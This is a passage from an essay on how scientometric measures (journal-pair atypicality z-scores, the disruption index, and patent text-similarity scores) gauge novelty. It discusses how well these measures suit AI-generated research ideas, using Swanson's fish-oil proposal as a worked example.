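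The z-score also depends on the size of the literature. If the literature grew fourfold and citing habits stayed the same, the textile pairs would appear 240 times against an expected 400, with a standard deviation of about 20. Their *z* would double to −8, while their commonness would stay at 0.6. The typical paper's median *z* rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s, and growth in the number of papers may explain part of that rise.

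According to *Change of perspective*, an overview of research on cited references, Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more than three times as likely as others to eventually rank among the top 1 percent by citations. To screen out trivial pairs, they counted a new pair of sources only if another paper reused it within the next few years, so their measure can't immediately score an idea that a model has just produced.

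### Fields, journals and units

The shuffle ignores subject matter, so it can replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology as readily as with another in quantum physics, provided the years match. Physicists hardly ever cite entomology, so pairs from within a field look far more common than chance, and many pairs across fields look rare. A low z-score may therefore mean little more than that a paper cites work from different fields. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* treats the work of Uzzi and colleagues as a study of interdisciplinarity.

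Atypicality and interdisciplinarity overlap but are not identical. Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40.1 percent of journal pairs from different disciplines scored below zero in the 1990s, so most such pairs were more common than chance would predict. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested two novelty measures on 230,854 physics articles, using papers linked to Nobel Prizes and to the American Physical Society's list of milestones as a check. Atypicality overlapped substantially with established measures of interdisciplinarity. The other measure, the first appearance of a combination, did not, but it had trouble separating novel articles from ordinary ones. Fontana and colleagues suggest that policymakers should reassess evidence that relies on either measure.

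In 2014, Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans repeated the analysis of Uzzi and colleagues with data from Scopus, another citation database, and looked at the effect of individual journals. They later wrote in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that most of the citation advantage of atypical papers came from a small number of extremely influential journals. One possible reason is that a journal such as *Nature* publishes across many fields and is cited very often, so we would expect papers to cite it alongside any specialist journal often by chance. Many of those pairs would then count as atypical because they occur less often than expected. If papers that cite *Nature* also tend to be highly cited for other reasons, their advantage will seem to come from the atypical pairs.

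Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, designed a simpler score that clearly shows the effect of fields. It is based on how many of a paper's references cite one another. With *N* references and *L* such links, the score is 1 − ∛(2*L*/(*N*(*N* − 1))), which is 0 if every reference is linked to every other and 1 if none are. Among 20,184 papers, uncited ones scored highest and those in *Science* and *Nature* scored lowest. Liang and colleagues suggest that some of the uncited papers are too novel to be recognized quickly. Another explanation is the mix of fields, since social science papers score higher than others and made up 43 percent of the uncited group but only 4 percent of the *Science* and *Nature* group.

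Results also depend on which items researchers count. According to Ke and colleagues, they have used journals, chemicals, keywords, concepts detected in the text and topics found by statistical models. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise separately for a paper's keywords (its contents) and its cited journals (its contexts), and found that both predicted whether the paper would be in the top 10 percent by citations. The two measures can differ, because a familiar method may reach a new audience, or two new concepts may appear together within a single journal. All these counts also miss ideas that add a new element. Zhao and Zhang give the example of the discovery of the virus SARS-CoV-2, which was new to science regardless of what its discoverers cited.

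Two studies of how AI affects human scientists' papers reached opposite results. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, found that health-science papers using deep learning made fewer new combinations of journals than other papers. Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, used the z-score method on 93 million papers from 2000 to 2021 and found that AI-related papers were more novel, by 0.69 standard deviations for papers in the middle of the novelty ranking and 0.76 for those near the top. The studies cover different fields, define an AI paper differently and compare papers at different levels, with Chen and colleagues comparing whole fields year by year. Part of the difference Chen and colleagues found could also come from citation patterns, because a biologist who uses machine learning will cite computer science journals alongside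 biology journals whether or not the idea is original.

### What an AI output has to supply

Any document with a bibliography can have a z-score, even an unpublished one. *Is novel research worth doing?* scored manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, and *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* scored grant proposals, using the median of each proposal's negative z-scores. Scoring a document takes a table of journal-pair scores for the right year, which requires access to a recent citation database. *SciSciNet*, an open dataset, has scores for 44 million published papers, but scoring a new document requires the scores of the journal pairs themselves.

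Many AI outputs have no bibliography. A research idea is often a paragraph or two, and someone has to ask the model for references, which it may invent. The method uses only journal names, so a list made up entirely of invented articles in real journals can get a normal score. An invented journal is a bigger problem because it has no citation history. Software must either drop it or treat every pairing that includes it as unprecedented, which inflates the novelty score.

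Real references can mislead too. A language model's training data include millions of human bibliographies, so when it adds references to a finished idea, it is likely to pick the ones people usually cite for that topic. The score then reflects human citing habits much more than the idea. An agent with a search tool cites what the search engine returned. A human paper's references are at least some evidence of what the authors read before they had the idea, although people also add citations afterwards to please reviewers.

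The alternative is to skip the references and extract a list of concepts from the text. This suits short ideas better, but someone has to decide what counts as a concept. If one idea mentions "solar cells" and another "photovoltaics", a program that doesn't merge synonyms will count two concepts and find new pairs that differ from old ones only in wording. The level of detail matters even more. The same proposal could be described as combining "diet" and "circulation", which is an old pair, or two specific molecules, which may be a new one. If a language model extracts the concepts, the way it tends to phrase them affects the score. Models also tend to propose ideas that bridge two fields, so small choices about where one field ends can change the result a lot.

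A random bibliography would also do well on these measures, even though there are no ideas behind it. The shuffle keeps every reference list at its original length, so the total number of pairs does not change. Because researchers cite neighbouring journals together far more often than chance predicts, most other pairs appear less often than expected. Two journals picked at random will usually be one of those pairs. A program that chose its references this way would probably get a median below zero, which hardly any human paper has, and come close to the maximum of 1 on the score of Liang and colleagues. Researchers have used reviewers' ratings on the F1000Prime platform to test separately whether experts consider high-scoring human papers novel.

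### Multiplying novelty by utility

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by scoring novelty and usefulness together. They represent a field of knowledge as a graph in which each node is a concept and each link has a letter for a type of relation. An idea is a path from one concept to another. A prompt specifies the start, the end, a set *I* of relations that the path must include, and a set *X* that it must avoid.

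The novelty of a path with *h* links is

*N* = α_*h* × *h* + α_*r* × *S*

where *S* is the average surprise of its relations (the negative logarithm of how common each one is) and the two α's are weights that the experimenter chooses. Longer paths through rarer relations are therefore more novel. Utility is

*U* = (1 + α_*I* × |*I*|) × (1 + α_*X* × |*X*|)

if the path starts and ends at the right concepts and obeys every constraint, and 0 if it does not. |*I*| and |*X*| are the numbers of required and forbidden relations, so harder prompts are worth more. The creativity score multiplies novelty by utility. A random jump between two distant concepts follows no link in the graph, so it is not a path at all and earns nothing, however unusual it is.

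They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on single links from such a graph. A test prompt then asked for a whole path, which the model had to assemble from memory. This design is more useful for the argument about recombination than any score from a citation database, because the experimenters know exactly what was in the training data, and that it contained the links but not the paths. A model that produces a long valid path has therefore joined links that it learned separately.

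Creativity scores improved predictably with model size, tested at 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, and with training compute. For a fixed number of parameters, there was a best model shape, and the largest models did best with about 8 layers and got worse with more. As prompts added constraints, models failed more often by breaking the constraints than by giving unoriginal paths. Novelty and utility traded off against each other at every model size. Schapiro and colleagues think this tradeoff may explain why research ideas from language models tend to be novel but hard to carry out.

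Some of that tradeoff may arise simply because errors accumulate along a path. If a model recalls each link correctly 95 percent of the time, a path of two links is valid about 90 percent of the time, and a path of ten links only about 60 percent. Longer paths are more novel by definition, so utility would fall as novelty rises even in a system with no particular difficulty in being creative. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* also gives a theoretical reason to expect some tradeoff. It derived a limit on how much novelty a combination can have at a given quality, similar in form to the limits on communication in information theory.

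It is unclear how far the result extends to large models. In one version of the paper's abstract, Schapiro and colleagues wrote that the tradeoff cast doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models. In the January 2026 revision, they instead pointed out that their largest model had 100 million parameters while leading models have billions, and called the results a starting point.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2026), by Schapiro and others, applies the same principle to real concepts and much stronger models. Its benchmark, KOMBINE, uses random pairs of well-known entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In three separate tasks, the model has to connect the two entities with a chain of true statements (association), find parallel structures in them (analogy), and find a general description that fits both and use it to invent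 a new concept (blending). Answers that fail a check on truth or validity get zero on every other measure, including originality.

The 35 models passed the check 59.0 percent of the time on association, 53.4 percent on analogy and 43.4 percent on blending. The 75 human participants, recruited online, passed 22.1, 32.9 and 12.8 percent of the time. Professional scientists or artists might have done better. Among the leading models, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a valid description for photosynthesis and bread. It described an activating agent that makes inert material rise into a structured, energy-rich product. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis.

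KOMBINE measures originality by comparing an answer with other answers to the same question, so an answer that scores as original may already be widely known. Like the graph task, it also supplies the unusual pair, so a model gets credit for connecting the two things well but not for noticing that they might be worth connecting, which was most of Swanson's achievement. Performance also depends partly on knowledge. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), KOMBINE scores had a correlation of 0.61 with a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.18 for a benchmark of scientific idea generation.

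### Scoring the fish-oil proposal

Swanson's proposal that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome would probably score low on all the journal measures. The fish oil and Raynaud's literatures both dealt with blood, and research on platelets and blood viscosity appears in much the same medical journals. A reference list that draws on both would consist mostly of ordinary journal pairs.

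The *z*-score does better when it is based on concepts, though less than one might expect. Suppose a database of 5 million articles had 2,000 on Raynaud's and 1,000 on fish oil. By chance, 0.4 articles would cover both. Nobody had connected the two topics, so the observed count is 0 and *z* is about −0.6. The many other pairs of small topics that have never appeared together would get similar scores.

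The first-time measure counts Swanson's pair of concepts as new. But it gives more weight to pairs that have less in common, and Swanson made his inference from what his two concepts shared. A random pair of medical terms with nothing in common would score higher.

The framework of Schapiro and colleagues represents the proposal as a path of two links, from fish oil to blood viscosity to Raynaud's. If both weights are 1 and each relation makes up a tenth of all links, the path's novelty is 2 + 2.3 = 4.3. A roundabout path of six equally rare links would score 8.3, so the framework would rate a longer version of the same idea as more novel. Unlike the other measures, it would give zero to a random pair with no true links between them.

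The framework would still check only that each link was true and that the path followed the prompt. Swanson's links were already in print in 1986, but fish oil could have thinned the blood without relieving cold fingers, so a clinical trial was needed to test whether it helped.

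## The disruption index

The disruption index depends on what later authors cite, whereas most journal-pair scores depend only on what a work cites. The index is high when they cite a work but not its sources, on the theory that the work has made those sources unnecessary.

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to study patents. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) write in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* that Funk and Owen-Smith drew on an older distinction between technologies that destroy the value of existing firms' skills and technologies that add to it. Funk and Owen-Smith thought the difference was one of degree. They also thought that citation counts alone missed it, because people may use an invention heavily because it reinforces current practice or because it upsets it.

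### Computing the score

The method sorts later works into three groups. Let *a* be the number that cite the work but none of its references, *b* the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work. Then

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Suppose 20 later papers cite a work but none of its references, 5 cite both, and 75 cite only the references. *D* is then (20 − 5)/100, or 0.15. That is a high score, since *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) gives 0.040 for an average paper and 0.131 for a Nobel-winning one.

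A score of 1 means that every later author who cites the work cites none of its sources. A score of −1 means that every later author who cites the work or its sources cites both. Researchers call works with negative scores "consolidating", and some of them are very important. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, mention the 1995 experiment that produced strong evidence for Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter that theorists had predicted decades earlier. The experiment won a Nobel Prize, and it gave later authors more reason to cite the older theory.

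The term *c* is meant to lower the score of a work that attracted little notice compared with its sources, but it pulls every score towards zero, which raises negative ones. If the numbers in the example were reversed, with 5 papers citing only the work and 20 citing it with its references, *D* would be −0.15. If the references then became popular and *c* rose from 75 to 975, *D* would be −0.015. The work would look less consolidating, even though nobody had used it differently.

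A work with few citations can also get a high score. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that three later papers are enough. If two cite the work but none of its references, one cites both the work and a reference, and no other paper cites the references, *D* is 0.33, about two and a half times the score of a typical Nobel winner.

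### Small teams and a long decline

A 2019 study in *Nature* helped make the index famous. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to more than 24 million papers published between 1954 and 2014 and found that small teams' papers tended to score higher than large teams'. They concluded that small teams open up new directions while large teams develop existing ones, and urged funders to pay attention to the difference.

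In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk computed the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that the average fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to near zero. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, note that a Trump administration policy paper on restructuring American research funding cites the result.

A third study, published in *Science* in 2026, found that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age and that countries with younger researchers produce more disruptive work. Larrègue and Gingras used its data to add the country names missing from its chart. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5 and 56 percent. The share was 34.3 percent in India and 26.9 percent in China, although Chinese researchers had about the same average career age as those in Iraq and Nigeria.

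Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or underfunded systems may cite different work, for example local references instead of internationally known ones. Low citation counts could also contribute, because a paper with a single citation gets a positive score whenever the citing paper cites none of its references. Either way, the ranking is hard to accept as a measure of breakthroughs.

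### Citation inflation

Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli offered a different explanation for the long decline. Authors now cite more sources than they used to. In the data used by Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. They rewrite the formula to isolate the effect:

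*D* = [(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)] / [1 + *c*/(*a* + *b*)]

The numerator compares the two kinds of paper that cite the work and always lies between −1 and 1, while the denominator has no upper limit. In the example, the numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 1 + 75/25 = 4, which gives 0.15 again.

If the number of papers published each year doubles, *a*, *b* and *c* all roughly double and the score stays the same. But longer reference lists mostly add to *c*. A work with more references has more sources that other papers can cite without citing the work, and one very popular reference can make *c* far larger than *a* and *b*. If *c* doubles to 150 in the example, *D* falls from 0.15 to 0.09 even though *a* and *b* haven't changed.

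The effect of reference count is large compared with the differences that people use the index to detect. Among 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, going from 5 references to 50 lowered the score by about 0.06, two thirds of the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Reference counts also distort comparisons between individual papers. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA cites 6 works and scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome cites 452 and scores −0.017.

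In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen and colleagues added a natural experiment. From 2011 to 2015, the journal *PNAS* published some articles in its ordinary format and others in a longer online format called PNAS Plus. The two were nearly indistinguishable except that PNAS Plus articles had longer reference lists, and the researchers report that the comparison confirmed their account. After controlling for reference and citation counts, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

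Park and colleagues have a partial answer. They shuffled the citations at random, much as Uzzi and colleagues had done for journal pairs, and used a version of the index that leaves out *c*. The average still fell over time in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one, so growth in *c* cannot be the whole explanation. Petersen and colleagues reply that this version is also biased, because scientists now cite themselves more. When a research group cites its last paper along with the sources it always uses, *b* rises even if the group's ideas are no less original.

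### Papers with no recorded references

A work with no references has no *b* and no *c*, so *D* equals *a*/*a*, which is 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the original study of the decline included many such works. A bug in plotting software had silently dropped the highest scores from the study's charts, which hid 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1.

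Holst and colleagues could not share the licensed database used in the original study, so they used SciSciNet, an open one. There, 97 percent of papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked the files of 100 such papers and found that 93 did cite sources. The database is missing references more often for older papers. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

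In a regression on SciSciNet data, the original study's control variables explained 15 percent of the variation in papers' disruption scores. Adding a variable for whether a paper had zero recorded references raised this to 95 percent, so most of the variation in that database reflected missing data.

Park and colleagues attribute much of the problem to SciSciNet. About 23 percent of its works score 1, compared with 4.3 percent in the Web of Science data they had used. The critics' sample included millions of editorials, obituaries and other items that rarely cite anything, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books. The Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, and had references for 45 of those 48. Some works with no references are landmarks, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography and Leo Kanner's first clinical description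 of autism.

They then tested whether the decline remained after they applied the critics' own corrections. When they added a variable for works without references, a paper's predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. When they removed those works from SciSciNet, the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because most scores are packed close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking. Petersen and colleagues had raised the same problem with earlier work on team size.

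Both sides' arguments appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, three years after the dispute began. By then the critics had softened their claim. Their comment was titled "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to their university in Brussels (VUB, 2026). "Partially" seems right, because missing references clearly inflate the early scores, but a smaller decline seems to remain after accounting for them. The size of that decline depends on the database and the formula. Curry and Waltman partly blame the stalemate on the Web of Science licence, which stopped Park and colleagues from sharing the data others needed to check their results. In October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw a possible compromise emerging.

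### Many formulas and many models

Researchers have proposed many variants of the index to fix these problems. The table applies some of them to the example, in which 20 papers cite only the work, 5 cite both it and its references, and 75 cite only the references. For the last row, we assume that only one of the 5 cites at least five of the references.

| Version | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
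| Original | Nothing | 0.15 |
| Without *c* | Leaves out papers that cite only the references | 0.60 |
| Weighted by impact | Multiplies the original by the work's citations | 3.75 |
| Five shared references | Counts a paper in *b* only if it cites at least five of the references | 0.20 |

The weighted version, which Funk and Owen-Smith also proposed, no longer lies between −1 and 1. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) points out that it can make a famous paper with a *D* near zero look extremely disruptive. A paper with 1,000 citations and a *D* of 0.01 would score 10, far more than the example. One alternative is to report *D* and the citation count separately and call a work revolutionary only if *D* is above zero and it has more than about 7 citations. Leibel and Bornmann's 2023 review found that the five-reference version agreed better with other evidence of disruption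 than the original did. The five-reference version ignores papers that share only one or two references with the work, since those references may have been cited out of habit.

Wang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, describes a new variant of the index that measures whether a disruptive paper stays disruptive. It checks whether later papers displaced high-scoring papers. In a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with age, but the chance of writing one that lasted rose from about 1 percent to 2.2 percent. Sam Arts of KU Leuven cautioned that a paper's survival in the citation network is different from the lasting influence of its idea.

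Researchers make other choices besides the formula. Wu and colleagues found that larger teams are less disruptive, while Petersen and colleagues found that the relationship is tiny and turns positive at eight or more authors. The groups used different databases. Wu and colleagues counted citations up to 2014, kept extreme cases and controlled for author characteristics. Petersen and colleagues counted citations for five years, dropped extreme cases and controlled for the numbers of citations and references. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

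Leibel and Bornmann reexamined this case in 2025 with a multiverse analysis, which means running a statistical test in every defensible way to see how much the results vary and which choices change them. Larger teams had lower disruption scores across the reasonable models, so Wu and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect. But the effect was so small that Leibel and Bornmann doubt it has any practical relevance, which weakens the advice to funders.

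### When unusual combinations displace nothing

Novelty and disruption are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) compared them across a database of 49 million papers. It measured novelty as atypicality, using the 10th-percentile *z*-score of Uzzi and colleagues with the sign reversed, so that higher values meant more unusual pairs of sources. Papers with higher atypicality tended to be less disruptive. This result corrected an earlier finding by the same authors.

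*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) explains this by arguing that recombination adds to existing work while displacement replaces it. When a paper connects two fields, readers have reason to consult both, so they cite it together with its sources. If a paper instead solves an old problem in a better way, readers can disregard the previous solution, and the author may have needed only the ordinary sources of one field.

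Some of the correlation may come from citing famous sources. Many atypical pairs involve journals such as *Nature*, whose papers are often famous. If a paper cites a famous source, later authors are likely to cite that source too, which adds to *b* and *c*. The same reference can then raise the atypicality score and lower the disruption index. The 2025 comparison also included 3,382 papers that had both a preprint and a published version, and revising the references changed both scores. A paper's central idea seldom changes much between preprint and publication, so both scores partly measure the reference list.

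Whether recombination correlates positively or negatively with disruption also depends on how one measures recombination. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, checked whether a paper's references cite one another. Across 53.8 million papers, those whose references did not were more disruptive, even after controlling for atypical journal pairs, but they got fewer citations and waited longer for them. *Triadic Novelty* (2025), which scores papers by how they connect topics, found a correlation of 0.40 between disruption and one raw score for new links among existing topics, but almost none for papers that expanded a field's range of topics.

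Atypicality scores measure whether a work makes unusual combinations, and disruption scores measure whether it displaces earlier work. A high score on one is poor evidence of the other property, so anyone who uses only one score to claim that an AI system produces "novel science" has not measured the other.

### What the index could show about an AI output

Most studies of the disruption index count citations over five years, so an AI output published in 2026 would not get its usual score until 2031. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) used windows of 12 to 24 months to study papers that people wrote with AI help. But a paper has few citations after a year, and a handful can produce almost any score.

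The index measures how other people used a work, not how its author produced it. Suppose a model interpolates by fitting a smooth curve through the results of ten papers that each measure a drug's effect at one dose. If doctors find the curve convenient and cite it without the ten papers, it will score close to 1. If a model instead reaches a result far outside its training data that confirms an old theory, later authors would cite the result and the theory together, as they do with Bose-Einstein condensation, giving the result a negative score. If a model copied an obscure thesis without citing it, the copy could score highly, since few later authors would know the thesis existed.

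A model that writes its own reference list can change its score without changing the work or who cites it. In the same example, if the model leaves out all the references, the 25 papers that cite the work all count towards *a*, and *D* is 1. If the model instead keeps its references and adds one very famous paper, which 1,000 other papers go on to cite without citing the model's work, *D* drops to 15/1,100, or 0.01.

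This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that cites the top results from a search engine will tend to choose famous papers, which push its paper's score towards zero. If a model invents its references, a citation database can't link them to any records and may list the paper as having no references. The paper then scores 1 with its first citation, the same fault that Holst and colleagues found in old papers. Human authors can also shape their reference lists, but they rarely leave them empty.

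The index could still help show, some years after publication, whether researchers had come to rely on a large body of AI results in place of earlier work. Evaluators could match each AI-produced paper with human papers from the same field and year that have reference lists of about the same length, after checking every list against the paper itself. They would use the same citation window for all papers, leave out those without references, and report *a*, *b* and *c* as well as the final score, so that readers could try other formulas. Given the argument over team size, they would also run the comparison under many reasonable models, because the difference may be small enough for one choice to reverse it.

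Even with this design, human attitudes would affect the score. Some researchers may avoid citing a paper by an AI, or prefer to cite a human who later explained the result. Others may let AI tools choose their references, so the citations would partly reflect how those tools select papers. A low score could mean that the AI results were unimportant, or only that people were reluctant to credit them.

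### What the index would make of Swanson

Swanson's fish-oil proposal drew on medical papers, but many of the people interested in it built literature-mining software and had little reason to cite his medical sources. Suppose that 27 literature-mining papers cite Swanson but not his sources, 3 medical papers cite both, and 400 papers (*c*) cite only the sources. *D* is then 24/430, or 0.06, slightly more disruptive than the average paper. Without *c* it is 24/30, or 0.8, which would make Swanson's paper look revolutionary.

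Both scores would come mainly from his method. Software developers cited him because he had shown how to find a hidden link between two literatures, while doctors kept reading about blood viscosity. The usual five-year window would close in 1991, before most of that software existed, so the official score would depend on the few people who cited him early. The formula doesn't include the result of the Albany trial, so the same citations would have given the same score even if the capsules hadn't helped anyone's fingers.

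## Distance from earlier patents and papers

Researchers compute journal-pair scores and the disruption index from citations rather than from the text of the work. Patent examiners have to read the text, and they test it separately for novelty and obviousness. Most text-based scores resemble the novelty test, but the complaint that an AI system "only recombines" is closer to a charge of obviousness.

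### Novelty and obviousness in patent law

Both tests apply to a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not make or sell without permission. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document discloses all of it. *State of the art under Art. 54(2)*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, forbids them to combine several documents to show this. They may not even combine two versions of an invention from the same document unless the document suggests doing so. Under the American rule, as reproduced by the patent consultancy BlueIron IP, one earlier reference must contain every element of the claim in the same arrangement but can use different terms.

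A claim that passes this test can still be obvious. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), examiners consider whether the invention would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a hypothetical person of ordinary skill who knows the relevant prior art. They can combine as many documents as that person would have. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court described this figure as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". It held that joining familiar elements by known methods is probably obvious if the result is predictable.

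In 1875, for example, the court struck down a patent on a pencil with an eraser at one end. The pencil still wrote and the eraser still erased, so joining them did nothing the two could not do separately.

The EPO's *Combining pieces of prior art* says that the need to combine documents may indicate an inventive step, provided that the invention is more than a collection of parts. American examiners also weigh evidence such as unexpected results or other people's failure to solve the problem. They cannot hold the inventor's method against the invention, so a discovery made by blind trial and error can qualify for a patent. In patent law, then, an invention that only recombines earlier work may or may not be obvious, and somebody who knows the field has to judge.

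Text-based scores can measure how far a document is from earlier ones, but not whether a competent practitioner, the "skilled person" of patent law, would have taken the same step.

### Words that were rare at the time

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) uses the text of patents partly because citation data are patchy. The patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had 10 citations by 2018, while a 2002 patent on a method of swinging on a swing had 11, some of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

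Their method starts from TF-IDF, a standard way of comparing documents. It weights each word in a document by multiplying the word's share of the text (term frequency) by a measure of how rare the word is across all documents (inverse document frequency). "Electricity" therefore counts for more than "process".

The usual version measures rarity over the whole collection, including documents written later. This causes trouble with a patent such as Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor, one of the first to use the phrase "alternating current". So many later patents used the phrase that it looks common, and the method gives it a low weight in the patent that helped introduce it. Kelly and colleagues therefore count only earlier patents:

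weight of a word = log(number of earlier patents / (1 + number of earlier patents containing the word))

Suppose there were 400,000 patents before Tesla's 1888 patent and 9 of them used the phrase "alternating current". The weight of the phrase is log(400,000/10), or 10.6. Suppose that by 1990, when General Motors received a patent on an alternating-current ignition system, there were 5 million patents and about 50,000 used the phrase. Its weight has dropped to log(100), or 4.6. To compare the two patents, the method uses the 1888 weights for both, so the phrase they share counts heavily.

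The similarity of two patents is the cosine between their lists of weights, which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Kelly and colleagues then add up a patent's similarities to all patents filed in the five years before it (backward similarity) and in the five years after it (forward similarity). The importance score is

*q* = forward similarity / backward similarity

If the backward sum for Tesla's patent were 4,000 and the forward sum 10,000, *q* would be 2.5. The General Motors patent resembles a great many patents, both earlier and later. If both its sums were 30,000, *q* would be 1.

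Some real patents show the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues counted how many patents within five years were at least 50 percent similar to each of four nineteenth-century patents.

| Patent | Similar earlier patents | Similar later patents |
|---|---|---|
| Elias Howe's sewing machine (1846) | 0 | 16 |
| Thomas Edison's film projector | 2 | 12 |
| An early telegraph patent of Bell's | 4 | 11 |
| A cover for petroleum lamps, picked at random | 7 | 5 |

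Only the backward similarity is available on the day someone files a patent, so we would have to wait five years to compute *q* for an AI-generated idea. Its *q* would also depend on how many patents were later filed in the field. If the number of filings rises by a fifth, forward sums rise by roughly a fifth, whatever the merits of the earlier patent. Kelly and colleagues can remove general trends by subtracting the average score for each year, but they admit that a surge of patenting in one field, as happened with software, could still make that field's patents look influential.

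### First uses of words and word pairs

A simpler approach is to look for words that no patent has used before. Arts, Hou and Gomez (2021), in *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*, did this for US patents filed from 1980 to 2018, using patents from before 1980 to establish which words were already in use. They removed very common words from each patent's title, abstract and claims and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "transistor" and "transistors" count as one word. Then they counted the words, two-word phrases, three-word phrases and pairs of words from anywhere in the patent that appeared for the first time.

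They measured a patent's impact by the reuse of its new words. Each new word adds 1 to the score, plus 1 for every later patent that uses it. The patent that introduced "finfet", the name of a transistor with a raised fin that takes up less space on a chip, gets 3,239 points for that word, because 3,238 later patents used it.

Only 10 percent of patents introduced a new word, but 80 percent have at least one new pair of words, so the number of new pairs matters more than whether a patent has any. That number depends heavily on length. The average patent has 61 distinct words, which form 1,830 pairs. A 20-word summary of an idea has 190 pairs, and an 80-word version of the same idea has 3,160. A wordy language model would therefore tend to outscore a terse human on the same idea unless the researcher controls for length.

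Arts and colleagues also measured distance, as 1 minus a patent's average similarity to all patents from the previous five years. The two approaches sometimes give conflicting results, even for inventions that later won major awards. The table gives each patent's percentile among all patents on distance and on the ratio of later to earlier similarity, which resembles Kelly's *q*.

| Patent | New word | Later patents using it | Distance percentile | Later/earlier percentile |
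|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus that causes AIDS | hiv-2 | 584 | 100th | 97th |
| Breast cancer gene | brca1 | 210 | 99th | 93rd |
| Lithium battery cathode | lifepo4 | 260 | 94th | 43rd |
| FinFET transistor | finfet | 3,238 | 29th | 80th |

The FinFET was the most reused of the four and the least distant. Its industry files an enormous number of patents, and its own patent apparently used ordinary transistor terms, such as gates, channels and substrates, so one new word among dozens would hardly change the average.

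Word pairs were the best of these measures at distinguishing award-winning patents from similar patents without awards. *Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023) later extended the approach to scientific papers and tested it on Nobel-winning papers and on literature reviews, which should contain few new ideas.

### Distance between embeddings

Comparing documents by word counts treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as unrelated. Embeddings largely avoid this by representing each document as a list of numbers, or vector, that is similar for documents with similar meanings. The usual distance between two documents is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction.

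In 2021, Sotaro Shibayama and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by the distances between the works it cites. They turned the title of each cited work into an embedding, calculated the distance between every pair, and used a high value, such as the largest or the 90th percentile, as the novelty score. Two articles in the same journal can be far apart on this measure, which journal-pair scores would miss. But the score still depends on the references, so invented ones distort it too.

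Other measures place the document itself in the space. The simplest is the minimum distance from the new idea to any paper in the reference corpus, which is the usual form of semantic novelty. Like the patent novelty test, it compares the idea with one document at a time.

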